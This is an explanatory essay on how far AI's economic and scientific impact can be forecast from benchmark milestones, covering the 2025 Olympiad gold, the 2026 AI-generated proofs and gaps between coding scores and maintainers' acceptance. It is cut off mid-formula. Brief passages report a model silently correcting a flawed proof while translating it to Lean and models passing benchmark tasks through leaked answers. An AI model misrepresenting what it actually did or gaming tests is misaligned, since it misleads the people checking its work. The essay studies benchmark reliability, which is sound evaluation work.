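# From benchmark milestones to economic and scientific transformation: how far AI's impact can be forecast

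## Milestones, transformation and what a forecast must connect

Some forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) give the date by which a system will be able to do a certain thing, such as prove a hard theorem or finish a week of programming unaided. Others give the effect that such systems will have on an economy or on the pace of science. AI systems have now passed many tests that once looked distant, but *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2026) describes the evidence on productivity in the economy as a whole as still "fairly muted". There is a gap, in both timing and size, between the effects that test results suggest and those that follow. This gap may make AI's impact hard to forecast, or it may only mean that the impact comes later than the tests suggest, and people would need to plan very differently for each case.

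A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. Wan and colleagues, for example, wrote or collected sets of 50 requests that a worker might give a language model (the kind of AI system behind chatbots). Each set covers one work activity, such as maintaining medical records or giving technical guidance to other staff. A second language model judges whether the tested model's answer is better or worse than a reference system's. A milestone is a publicly recognised result on a benchmark or in a contest, such as the gold-medal score that AI systems reached at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025.

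Benchmark scores have no common unit, so 60% on one test can't be compared with 60% on another. The time horizon provides one. It is the length of task, measured by the time a skilled human needs, that a model can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, estimated a time horizon of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, which was the AI company Anthropic's newest model in December 2025. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, cites this estimate.

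Uplift is the change in a person's or team's output caused by access to AI. To measure it, a researcher has to compare work done with the AI to similar work done without it. A model can do very well on a benchmark but give its users little uplift, for instance if checking its answers takes up the time it saves.

### What counts as transformation

A transformative effect is a change in economic growth or scientific output large enough to show in aggregate figures, though people dispute how large it must be. The term "transformative AI" goes back to Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) defines it as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Readers kept confusing this with the "fourth industrial revolution"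 of business conferences, so Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, charted six measures of human power and well-being across recorded history. These measures changed far more after the industrial revolution than after the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars.

This definition is a flawed target for forecasts because, as *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) argues, it is far from obvious what "comparable to the industrial revolution" would mean in practice. Forecast dates are also hard to interpret. Open Philanthropy gave transformative AI at least a 10% chance by 2036, but Muehlhauser explains that the effects need only be more or less locked in by then and could arrive later. The forecast therefore gives a date for the technology rather than for the effects that define it as transformative.

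Sarma and colleagues report that forecasters often make Karnofsky's definition measurable by turning it into a tenfold acceleration of economic growth. For the United States that means around 30% a year, a figure that Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, take from earlier work by Tom Davidson. An economy growing at 30% a year doubles in under three years, compared with about 35 years at 2%.

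Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, in *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI*, list growth and innovation among nine "Grand Challenges" for economists, and their threshold for transformative AI is lower. As Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports it, AI is transformative if it increases the growth of total factor productivity (output per combined unit of labour and capital) by at least three to five times the historical average. The resulting figure depends on which historical average is used. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the survey by Karger and colleagues, gives around 2% a year for the United States after the Second World War, which would put the threshold at 6 to 10% if "times" means a simple multiple. With an average of 1%, the threshold would be 3 to 5%.

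Changes well short of every threshold above would still matter. *Understanding AI and productivity*, from the Economic Innovation Group (EIG), an American research organisation, considers a lasting rise in productivity growth from 1.5% to 2.2% a year. After a decade, GDP per head would be 7% higher than without the rise, a substantial gain that would show in the aggregate figures.

The remaining definitions concern science. Those in circulation mostly describe what the AI can do, though the threshold could also be stated as a multiple of present output, such as ten years' worth of discoveries in one. LessWrong's *Transformative AI*, an entry on an online forum, quotes Karnofsky's more detailed criteria, which include AI that fulfils all the necessary functions of human scientists, unaided, in developing another technology. Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, in *Introduction for “The Economics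 of Transformative AI”*, asked the contributors to their volume to assume millions of systems at the level of the best human minds, each working 10 to 100 times faster than any human. Scientific output need not rise in proportion to thinking speed, because experiments and regulatory approval would still take time.

### From a score to an aggregate effect

Four steps separate a benchmark score from a transformative effect. First, a language model that does well on a benchmark of legal questions must produce finished work that people can rely on, such as a contract review that a lawyer can send to the client without redoing it. Second, that work must raise the firm's output. A law firm also meets clients, negotiates and waits for courts, so faster reviews alone may not let it close more cases. Third, other firms must adopt the system and use it for more than occasional emails. Fourth, the gain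 must be large enough, across enough industries, to raise GDP or total factor productivity. Even a real gain may not appear in these statistics. Agrawal and colleagues cite work by Coyle and Poquiz on how GDP misses free digital goods and improvements in the quality of services.

People may make little use of AI even for tasks where it could save them a lot of time. Wan and colleagues simulated workers using a chatbot and estimated that current models could save substantial time on at least half of the tasks in 47% of US occupations. Use of Claude was low for 79% of the tasks where they predicted large savings. Because the savings are simulated and the usage figures cover only one company's product, the true gap between potential and actual use could be much smaller. Wan and colleagues also warn that saving time on a task does not guarantee higher productivity or job losses.

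Sarma and colleagues use a coarser chain of three stages, in which a capability exists, organisations deploy it, and society begins to change measurably. They point out that a researcher who predicts artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that does most economically valuable work at human level or above) by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 can both be right, because they are forecasting different stages.

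### The milestone and the lag

The time side of the problem fits in one line:

**date of impact = date of milestone + lag**

Variation in the lag between a milestone and its effect makes the effect harder to forecast, even when the average lag is short. If every milestone led to its effect after exactly thirty years, anyone who could date the milestone could date the effect just as accurately by adding thirty. The forecast would be far worse if the lag averaged only five years but ranged from six months to twenty years. The same holds for the size of the effect. If a fixed tenth of every technical gain reached the economy, forecasters could divide by ten, but no single ratio works if the share is a half in one industry and a hundredth in another.

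The standard deviation, roughly the typical size of an error, puts numbers on this. If errors about the milestone and errors about the lag are independent, their squares add:

**SD of impact date = √(SD of milestone date² + SD of lag²)**

The figures below are an illustration and come from no data.

| Milestone date known to within | Lag known to within | Impact date known to within |
|---|---|---|
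| 1.5 years | 8 years | 8.1 years |
| 0 (exactly) | 8 years | 8.0 years |
| 1.5 years | 1 year | 1.8 years |
| 0 (exactly) | 1 year | 1.0 year |

When the lag between a milestone and its impact is poorly known, a perfect forecast of the milestone reduces the error in the impact forecast by only about seven weeks, but it nearly halves the error when the lag is well understood. The usefulness of better capability forecasts for predicting impact therefore depends on how well the lag is known.

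The formula needs three qualifications. First, the errors may not be independent. A slump in investment could delay both the milestone and the adoption that follows, which would increase the total error. Alternatively, firms and power grids might not be ready for an unexpectedly early milestone, so the errors would partly cancel. In the first row of the table, a correlation of 0.5 gives about 8.8 years and a correlation of −0.5 gives about 7.4, so the result changes little. Second, the lag is itself the sum of four steps in the chain. If each step were independently uncertain by four years, the lag would be uncertain by eight, and halving the uncertainty of one step would reduce that only to 7.2. Third, a milestone may never lead to a broad effect, and a standard deviation in years cannot represent that outcome.

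A survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues discuss suggests that people know little about the lag. In 2023 the median answer gave an even chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, and that labour would be fully automated, which also requires deployment, by 2116. That implies a lag of 69 years. A year earlier the dates were 2060 and 2164, a lag of 104 years, so the capability date moved by 13 years and the lag by 35. Sarma and colleagues treat much of this as an effect of wording, which means that the respondents have no firm view of the lag and that 69 years should not be taken as a considered estimate.

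### Three positions on the gap

**The gap is long and unpredictable.** On this view, AI's impact depends on conditions that milestones do not track, and may come suddenly once those conditions are in place. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) gives a mechanism, with an example in which the most productive size of a firm is 1.75/(1 − *c*) − 1 workers, where *c* stands for how well its members, human or AI, coordinate. Raising *c* from 0.75 to 0.80 increases the best size from 6 to about 8, while the same gain from 0.94 to 0.99 increases it from about 28 to 174. Once *c* reaches 1, a larger firm is always more productive. Benchmarks that test one system alone would not show *c* approaching 1. Imas, Koh and Legg stress that these results are consequences of assumptions, not empirical forecasts, and call this formula a little "ad hoc".

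**The gap is long but follows known patterns.** The main evidence for this position is historical. Sarma and colleagues report that in American manufacturing, sector-wide productivity gains came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity, and many economists expect AI to follow the same pattern. That range is too wide to be much use. If every lag between 20 and 40 years is equally likely, the standard deviation is 5.8 years, and the impact date in the table would be uncertain by about 6 years. People who hold this position therefore need more detailed patterns that would let them distinguish slow cases from fast ones in advance.

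**Some expect the gap to be short because capable systems will close it themselves.** Software spreads over the internet almost at once, and OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, had 100 million users within two months. Sarma and colleagues add that a sufficiently capable AI might speed up its own deployment. Factories had to reorganize around the electric motor, whereas an AI could perhaps do some of the reorganizing needed to use it. However, sign-ups don't establish that productivity has risen, and the argument relies on abilities that the milestone may not demonstrate.

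### The growth forecasts of 2026

The positions imply very different economies. Wan and colleagues compare the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that GDP will gain a total of roughly 0.9 to 1.6% over a decade with the prediction by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI could enable sustained growth of 10 to 20% a year. At Amodei's rates, an economy would grow to between 2.6 and 6.2 times its original size in ten years.

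Most of the economists Karger and colleagues surveyed are much closer to Acemoglu, and doubts about the technology are not the main reason. On average, they gave a 61% chance of moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030, and their median forecast for growth that year was 2.5%. When asked to assume the rapid scenario, in which AI surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, they still forecast only 3.5% growth for 2050, with a range from 1 to 7%. Their reasons included slow adoption and limits on energy and chips. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that the historical data shown in the survey may have pulled the answers towards past values.

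They also measured the sources of disagreement. Each economist gave probabilities for the AI scenarios and a range for growth, both overall and under rapid progress, and the researchers used these to split up the variance of the growth forecasts for 2030. Disagreement about the pace of AI made up 0.3% of it, disagreement about growth at a given pace made up 16.1%, and nearly all the rest was each economist's own uncertainty. They cite 2025 work by Cunningham that concluded the opposite, that the dispute is about the AI and not the economics. The scenarios combine coding with robotics, so two people who imagined "rapid" progress may have had different kinds of AI in mind. Such misunderstandings would have to account for about half of the 16.1% to reverse the result, and the economists' written explanations do not suggest that they do. But the survey may have missed people with the most extreme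 views of AI progress, and Cunningham could well be right about them.

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from Anthropic's own institute, models three paths on which GDP in 2030 is 1.6%, 8.3% or 32% higher than it would be without AI, but assigns them no probabilities. Growth reaches 15% a year on the steepest path, yet almost all of the divergence between the paths comes after 2027. The muted effects on the labour market so far are consistent with the start of any of them, so we cannot yet tell from current data which path the economy is on. If the effects stay modest, existing institutions need only small adjustments. On the steepest path, nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed by 2030, and governments may have to change how people receive an income.

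## The Mathematical Olympiad gold medal and what followed it

In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that an experimental language model had reached a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics contest for secondary-school students. On each of two days, contestants have four and a half hours to solve three problems, and human experts mark every written proof out of seven. A right answer without a proof earns at most one point. The two models solved the same five of the six problems, for 35 of 42 points, just enough for gold. They wrote in ordinary mathematical prose and could submit only one attempt.

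Within sixteen months of the gold medal, AI systems were producing proofs that mathematicians had sought for decades. These theorems have so far changed little outside mathematics.

### From AlphaProof to general language models

Google had come close to gold in 2024 with a very different system, AlphaProof, which writes only in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. In an essay published shortly before the 2025 contest, Epoch AI (2025), a research organisation that tracks AI progress, explained that AlphaProof was narrow because it did only mathematics and left the geometry to a second specialised system, AlphaGeometry2. Google also let AlphaProof run for several days. The two systems together solved four of the six problems.

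One of the four was a problem that almost no human contestant solved. People solve it by establishing general properties of an unknown function one after another, for example that it never takes the same value twice. AlphaProof applied the given condition repeatedly to build a long case-by-case argument. Lean guarantees that the argument is valid, but Epoch AI suspects that most mathematicians would call the approach a dead end for interesting problems.

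General language models, by contrast, could attempt almost any task but were poor at proofs. They had become good at mathematics through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, but this training relied heavily on problems with short answers that are easy to mark. On the 2025 United States olympiad, which has the same format, the best models on the market solved two of the six problems. Winning a gold medal with proofs written in prose, without Lean, was therefore new for this kind of system.

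### What the six problems could show

Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the competition revealed little because of bad luck in the choice of problems. It uses difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team, on whose scale 30 is "medium-hard" and 50 is "brutal".

| Problem | Field | Rating | What the two models did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Combinatorics and geometry | 5 | Solved it, with paragraphs of algebra in place of a one-sentence geometric step |
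| 2 | Geometry | 20 | Solved it by long calculation |
| 3 | Number theory | 25 | Solved it by the route people take |
| 4 | Number theory | 15 | Solved it by the route people take |
| 5 | Algebra | 15 | Solved it by the route people take |
| 6 | Combinatorics | 50 | Did not find the right answer |

An Olympiad usually has two hard problems, but this one had only one, and Chen has rated only two others that highly since 2000. The result therefore placed the models' ability somewhere between 25 and 50 on his scale, a range AI had already reached. Google's Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini model, had solved a problem rated 30 in May, and AlphaProof had solved one rated 40 the year before. Even Gemini 2.5 Pro, which anyone could use, solved problem 3 in tests by the evaluation project MathArena. For each of its four attempts, the model wrote 32 drafts and chose one by judging them against each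 other in a knockout.

Problem 3 was the hardest that the medal-winning models solved, and it gives an idea of what "medium" means here. It concerns functions *f* that turn each positive integer into a positive integer and satisfy one condition for every *a* and *b*:

**f(a) divides b^a − f(b)^f(a)**

Contestants must find the smallest number *c* for which f(n) is never more than *c* times *n*. The answer is 4, and the proof has five steps.

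1. Set both *a* and *b* equal to *n*. Then f(n) divides n^n − f(n)^f(n). It obviously divides the second term, so it must divide n^n as well. For a prime *p*, this means that f(p) is either 1 or a power of *p*.
2. Suppose f(p) is greater than 1 for some odd prime *p*. Then *p* divides b^p − f(b)^f(p) for every *b*. By Fermat's little theorem, raising a number to the power *p*, or to a power of *p*, does not change its remainder on division by *p*. So *b* and f(b) always leave the same remainder. Now take any other odd prime *q* that does not leave remainder 1. Then f(q) cannot be 1 either, and the argument repeats with *q* in place of *p*. There are infinitely many such primes, and all of them divide b − f(b), which must therefore be zero. So either f(n) = n for every *n*, or f(p) = 1 for every odd prime.
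3. In the second case, suppose an odd prime *r* divides f(n). Setting *a* to *n* and *b* to *r* shows that *r* divides r^n − 1, which is impossible. So f(n) is always a power of 2.
4. Set *a* to *n* and *b* to 3. Since f(3) = 1, f(n) divides 3^n − 1. If *n* is odd, step 1 forces f(n) to be 1. If *n* is even, the largest power of 2 that divides 3^n − 1 is four times the largest that divides *n*. Either way f(n) is at most 4n.
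5. The function with f(4) = 16, f(n) = 2 for all other even numbers and f(n) = 1 for odd ones satisfies the condition and reaches the limit.

Both models' proofs followed this path with minor variations, and Chen's reference solution takes it too. Most of the steps begin by substituting a natural value into the condition and seeing what follows. Problem 6, which has no such starting point, asks for the fewest rectangular tiles that can cover a grid of 2025 by 2025 squares so that exactly one square in every row and column stays uncovered. The obvious arrangement takes 4,048 tiles and the best takes 2,112. No language model found that number, let alone proved that it is the minimum.

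Epoch AI does credit the models with reliability. In a single submission, they produced five proofs without a logical gap, in a form that no computer could check for them. In many kinds of professional work, too, experts can recognise a good result but nobody can write an automatic test for it.

Part of Epoch AI's argument carries less weight because Chen's scale measures how hard problems are for people. Problem 1 was the easiest for humans, yet every publicly available model that MathArena tried failed to solve it, while the experimental models solved it, though clumsily. Epoch AI also claims only that this set of problems could not reveal new abilities, which leaves open whether the models had any.

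### From set problems to open ones

Scores on harder tests soon rose. FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of difficult problems whose answers a computer can check, and Tier 4 is its hardest level. The best Tier 4 score was about 5% in July 2025. By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 97.6%, according to the Chinese outlet QbitAI. The two scores come from slightly different sets, because Epoch AI found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and cut Tier 4 from 50 problems to 43 when it corrected the set. Faulty problems would have lowered scores on the old set, but by far too little to explain the rise.

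A test with known answers cannot show that a system can do new mathematics. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes an intermediate step in February 2026, when the company ran a model on ten research-level problems that specialists had already solved. Experts had to read each attempt to judge it. Epoch AI went further by using open problems from Paul Erdős, each stated in the formal language Lean. Earlier tests with open problems tended to use questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check, such as building an object with a certain property. Most open problems require a proof of a general statement, which a computer can check if it is written in Lean.

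In May an unreleased OpenAI model disproved Erdős's conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* followed that summer. The company first said that there had been no progress on the main result for any of the ten problems in at least a decade. Experts who read the proofs told Scientific American that two of the most exciting ones used ideas from recent papers without citing them properly. The proofs may still be correct, but the complaint weakens the claim that the model supplied the ideas.

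OpenAI made a much larger claim on 8 September. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and one of the Clay Mathematics Institute's seven $1 million Millennium Prize Problems asks whether the equations can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports a proof that a smooth outside force can make the speed of a fluid initially at rest grow without limit in a finite time. The official wording of the problem allows such a force. Whether the same can happen without an outside force is a separate question.

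About 10,000 AI agents worked at once and found the proof after 88 hours. OpenAI's staff steered the work by moving agents to Navier–Stokes after others had solved a related problem without viscosity, assigning different versions of the question to different groups, and passing useful findings between them. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) puts the cost at $6 to 10 million at OpenAI's public prices. Mathematicians had already sensed that this would be the next of the seven Millennium Prize Problems to be solved. Two of them, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, were close to solving it, and Buckmaster believes that OpenAI had learned of their approach. OpenAI denies having used their work.

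On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results. It had posed about 4,000 problems to the model and published what it judged significant. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that most results came from one fixed procedure that used about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing per result, far less than the Navier–Stokes proof. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* lists some very large claims, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question in theoretical computer science, and an answer to a problem about operator algebras that dates from the 1940s. These figures do not give a success rate, because a family can contain several results and OpenAI chose what to publish. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700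 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology has asked the company to release the problems that the model failed to solve.

Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) describes three more announcements, made on 26 October. OpenAI said that its model had proved the Kakeya conjecture, a problem in geometry, in every dimension. It also claimed to have refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a proposed limit on how fast any algorithm can solve certain problems, and to have proved that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies particle physics, rests on sound mathematics. Proving this about Yang–Mills theory is half of another Millennium problem.

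On 20 November Alpöge announced that, with Anthropic's Claude, he had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He chose the approach, and Claude then made advances that went beyond his knowledge of parts of the subject. The same day he and Buckmaster claimed that a fluid can break down without outside force.

### Claimed, formalised and proved

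Lean confirms only that a piece of code proves the statement at the top of the file. As Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* explains, a person must still check that this statement matches the original problem. A valid Lean proof also doesn't show that the prose version is right, because an AI system translating the argument into Lean may repair or replace it.

In a small example from *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra a deliberately flawed proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative for x ≥ −1 and asked it to translate the proof into Lean. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², but the model returned a valid proof with the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Anyone who saw only that the code ran might have concluded that the original argument was sound.

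Bastounis and colleagues found mismatches of this kind in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes work. At one point the paper bounds a quantity using four extra derivatives of another, whereas the Lean code needs five and so proves something weaker. Elsewhere the code reaches a different bound by a different argument. They accept that the Lean proof establishes the theorem and do not claim that the written proof is false, but the written proof needs the same review as any other.

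The table sorts the main claims by how far the checking had gone in the latest reports, which run to early December 2026.

| Result | Lean proof | Human checking | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes with an outside force | Complete | Mathematicians generally accept the theorem; the written proof does not match the code | NPR; Bastounis and colleagues |
| Exponential Time Hypothesis is false | Public | Three specialists, two of whom helped to formulate the hypothesis, took on the review | Inc. Russia |
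| Navier–Stokes without a force | A numerical certificate that the proof needs is unreleased | None known outside the team | Hindustan Times |

Yang–Mills existence has a complete Lean proof of around a million lines. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that five outside physicists convened by OpenAI declared on 10 November that the code matches the problem. They do not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof, which OpenAI had not published.

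The reported proof of the Riemann hypothesis has the strongest certification. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two organizations that maintain Lean and its main library certified both the statement and the proof a day after the announcement. The code is about 17 million lines long. The certificate covers the classical hypothesis, while Alpöge also claims to have proved a more general version. The Clay Institute has not decided whether to award the prize.

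The October manuscripts vary in how well they have been checked. OpenAI withdrew three within a day, after somebody found a sign error, and revised fourteen others. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) puts the share of main results with a Lean version at about 42%, so more than half are only claims until someone checks them. Sutherland expects most of the work to be correct or fixable but thinks that some of the unformalised proofs contain errors, perhaps serious ones.

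### What the medal predicted

The Navier–Stokes proof came about fourteen months after the gold medal, so people who took the medal as a sign that AI would soon do research mathematics were right. But the score itself was weak evidence for that forecast. AlphaProof had solved a harder problem in 2024, and Epoch AI remarked a year later that little had been heard of it since. By 2025, the kind of system had changed. A general language model could read papers, write code and work alongside thousands of copies of itself, and an Olympiad tests none of these abilities.

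The medal was much less useful for predicting AI's effects outside mathematics. Engineers already use the Navier–Stokes equations every day, and a proof that the equations can fail in a specially constructed flow gives engineers no new way to design a wing. Buckmaster thinks deeper insight into the equations could lead to better models of turbulence and lift, but that insight has yet to arrive. Mathematicians told NPR that OpenAI's 166 pages were close to unreadable and had taught them little. Physicists have long trusted Yang–Mills theory because its predictions closely match experiments. Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the Yang–Mills problem, calls the proof a very important milestone but told Mint that it probably won't change how physicists work.

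The Riemann hypothesis is similar, since many published results already assume it. Refuting the Exponential Time Hypothesis is more likely to be useful in practice, because the claimed disproof is itself a faster algorithm. But "faster" here means that running time grows more slowly as problems become very large, so the algorithm could still be slower than existing software at the sizes businesses deal with.

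Automating proofs is also likely to have little economic effect, because few people are paid to prove theorems. Suppose, for illustration, that a country spends 0.01% of its GDP on proving theorems and AI then does all of that work for free. The direct saving would be 0.01% of GDP, or about two days' growth at 2% a year. For any larger gain, other people must understand the proof, turn it into a method, build the method into software and test the product, and a faster proof does not speed up any of these steps.

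Those who expect wider effects reply that the medal mattered as a measure of general ability rather than for the theorems themselves, and that this ability is valuable in software and science. Reinforcement learning needs a way to tell success from failure. Mathematical answers and the tests that programmers write for their code both provide one, so companies can train a single model on mathematics and programming. In OpenAI's Navier–Stokes project, GPT-6 Astra, a model that the company sells for general use, wrote and checked the Lean code in 17 hours, which shows how closely the two skills are related.

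The reply is a good one as far as programming goes. Before the 2025 contest, Epoch AI judged that a medal for a language model would help mathematicians but not clearly anyone else, and that creative problem-solving would be the real sign of broader usefulness. By that standard, the research results of 2026 are much better evidence than the medal was. But they still come from mathematics, where a computer can reject thousands of wrong attempts with little effort. Software tests can also reject wrong attempts automatically, though they miss errors that Lean would catch. A laboratory has to run the experiment and wait for the result. If the same training does carry over, it should raise output in software well before it raises output in experimental science, and programmers' output will be a better guide to economic effects than another Olympiad.

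## What benchmark scores leave out

Benchmark builders tend to choose tasks from the few jobs where work can be checked as easily as the proof-checking software Lean checks mathematics. This is one of several reasons a score can overstate what an AI system would achieve in a workplace. For forecasting, the size of the overstatement matters less than whether it is consistent across years and kinds of work.

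### Work that is easy to grade

*How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) compares what benchmarks test with what Americans do for a living. The study covers 43 benchmarks, containing 72,342 tasks, for AI agents, which are systems that act step by step in an environment such as a web browser. The researchers used a language model to match a sample of about 10,000 tasks to the US government's catalogue of occupations and work activities. The model's answers agreed with those of two human annotators about 90% of the time.

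Programming dominates AI benchmarks. Wan and colleagues, citing the study by Wang and colleagues, put mathematics and coding at 39.7% of benchmarking effort and 3.5% of US jobs. Wang and colleagues themselves put the job share at 7.6%, still far below the share of effort. They estimate that 88% of management work and 70% of legal work is digital, yet management accounts for 1.4% of the benchmark examples and law for 0.3%. *Toward Agent Benchmarks That Reflect Human Work*, a summary of the study from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that employers pay managers about $1.33 trillion a year, more than twice what they pay people in computing and mathematics.

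Wang and colleagues argue that benchmarks neglect management because designers prefer tasks that they can state in a few sentences and verify automatically. A manager's goals are often vague, and it can take months to find out that a decision was wrong. The same bias appears in the skills that benchmarks test. They concentrate on finding information and working with computers, and largely leave out dealing with other people, which nearly every job requires.

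Together, the 43 benchmarks cover 13 of 23 broad job families (56.5%) and 35 of 41 skills (85.4%). These figures are generous, since a single matching task is enough to count a whole job family as covered. By this measure, OpenAI's GDPval, a benchmark built from professionals' work, covers nearly half of the job families, but Wan and colleagues point out that its 44 occupations are under 5% of those in the United States.

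Most existing benchmark scores are for coding, which would matter little if programming ability carried over to everything else. Wang and colleagues accept that better software skills could speed up other kinds of work, since agents can write programs to do parts of it. But nobody can tell from coding scores how well an agent would run a department.

### What code maintainers accept

Programming has so many benchmarks that it is the field where researchers can best compare a score with the judgement of people who would use the work. For years the standard test was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, the model receives a project's code and a description of something that needs fixing, then edits the code. The edit passes or fails based on unit tests, short programs that check whether other code behaves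 as intended.

In a real project, a change goes in only when a maintainer accepts it. In March 2026 METR, the evaluation group behind the time-horizon estimates, published a study of how often maintainers would accept changes written by AI. Four active maintainers from three of the projects, scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, reviewed 296 AI-written changes covering 95 of the 500 problems. They weren't told whether a person or a model had written each change. The changes came from five models, the oldest being Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newest Claude 4.5 Sonnet.

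Of these changes, 265 had passed the unit tests. METR assumed that maintainers would reject any change that failed the tests. To check this, it had the maintainers review 31 failed changes covering 27 problems, and they found a valid fix for only one problem.

Maintainers also disagree with each other and with their own past decisions, so a rejection doesn't always mean the code is bad. METR therefore mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR took this as the best achievable result and divided the models' acceptance rates by it, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted scores 50%.

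On that adjusted scale, acceptance was on average 24.2 percentage points below the automatic score, with a standard error of 2.7. Roughly half of the changes that passed the tests would not have gone into the project. Without the adjustment, the difference is 34.9 points. Maintainers rejected some changes over style or a project's conventions. Other changes did not fix the problem or broke something else, and the tests had missed it. METR also tried counting a change as a success if the maintainer thought it was at least 80% of the way to being acceptable, and the results were very similar.

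The study does not show that the models could not write acceptable code. Each agent had one attempt and never saw the maintainer's comments, whereas a human developer would normally revise the change and resubmit it. METR thinks better instructions could solve many of the remaining problems. The review was unrealistic in other ways. Maintainers lacked their usual automatic checks and might have recognised an old human-written change, but METR told them to overlook missing tests, which helped the models. Claude 4.5 Sonnet dates from September 2025, so current models may do much better.

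For a forecaster, the trend in the gap between the automatic score and maintainers' acceptance matters more than the average gap. METR estimated that acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the score, but the standard error was 5.5. When it included only models that were the best available at their release, the estimate fell to 4.1 with a standard error of 12.1, which is no evidence of a trend. Even if acceptance does rise more slowly, maintainers could be accepting a constant share of what passes the tests. If that share were always half, a rise in the score from 40% to 80% would bring a rise in acceptance from 20% to 40%, and a forecaster could predict acceptance by halving the score. METR's data are not enough to tell whether the share is constant or changing.

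### Faulty tests and leaked answers

SWE-bench Verified got its name because 93 software developers screened it, with three reviewing each problem, but they missed many faulty tests. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems, had tests that reject correct solutions, according to The Decoder's article *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. Those problems make up about 16% of the full set. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. Epoch AI, which had earlier estimated an error rate of 5 to 10%, now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

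Tests that reject correct work make a model look worse than it is, while prior exposure to the answers makes it look better. The audit's findings may be consistent with METR's check, in which maintainers found almost no valid work among the failed changes, because a faulty test lowers the score only when a model submits a correct solution. METR's check also covered just 27 problems. If wrongful rejections were more common than it suggests, METR's acceptance rates are somewhat too low.

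OpenAI advised developers to switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer and more realistic tasks. Within eight months the best pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. OpenAI then audited that benchmark too, and *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. An automatic filter first flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents then investigated each one, running the tests and reading past attempts, and a researcher made the final decision, finding 200 broken tasks. Separately, five experienced engineers reviewed each flagged task and together judged 249 of them broken.

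The auditors found four main faults. Some tests require details that the instructions don't mention, such as the way a programmer chose to build a feature. Some instructions leave out whole requirements that the hidden tests enforce, and others point the model towards the wrong behaviour. Other tests check too little, so a model can pass with an incomplete solution. Much of this happens because developers wrote the original tests to check one particular change after discussing it at length, and had no reason to allow for every other correct solution.

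The audit makes the score of 80.3% hard to interpret. By the agents' lower count, weak tests were the main fault in 4.1% of all tasks, and another 23% or so had faults that can fail a correct solution. A model that failed only those 23% would score about 77%. The best model scored higher, so if the audit is right, it passed some tasks whose requirements it had no proper way to know. It may have guessed the usual naming conventions or remembered the published code. There could also be more faulty tasks, because the engineers looked only at those the filter had flagged. OpenAI has withdrawn its recommendation.

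Scores can also change when the model stays the same. In February 2026 Epoch AI upgraded the tools, software environment and limits it gives models on SWE-bench Verified, and the models' scores improved significantly. A chart that mixed old and new runs would show gains that came from the testing setup.

Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, offer a simple model of how a fixed benchmark wears out. They define how well a question separates the best AI systems as

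**discriminating power = φ(difficulty − ability of the best models) × (1 − exposure)**

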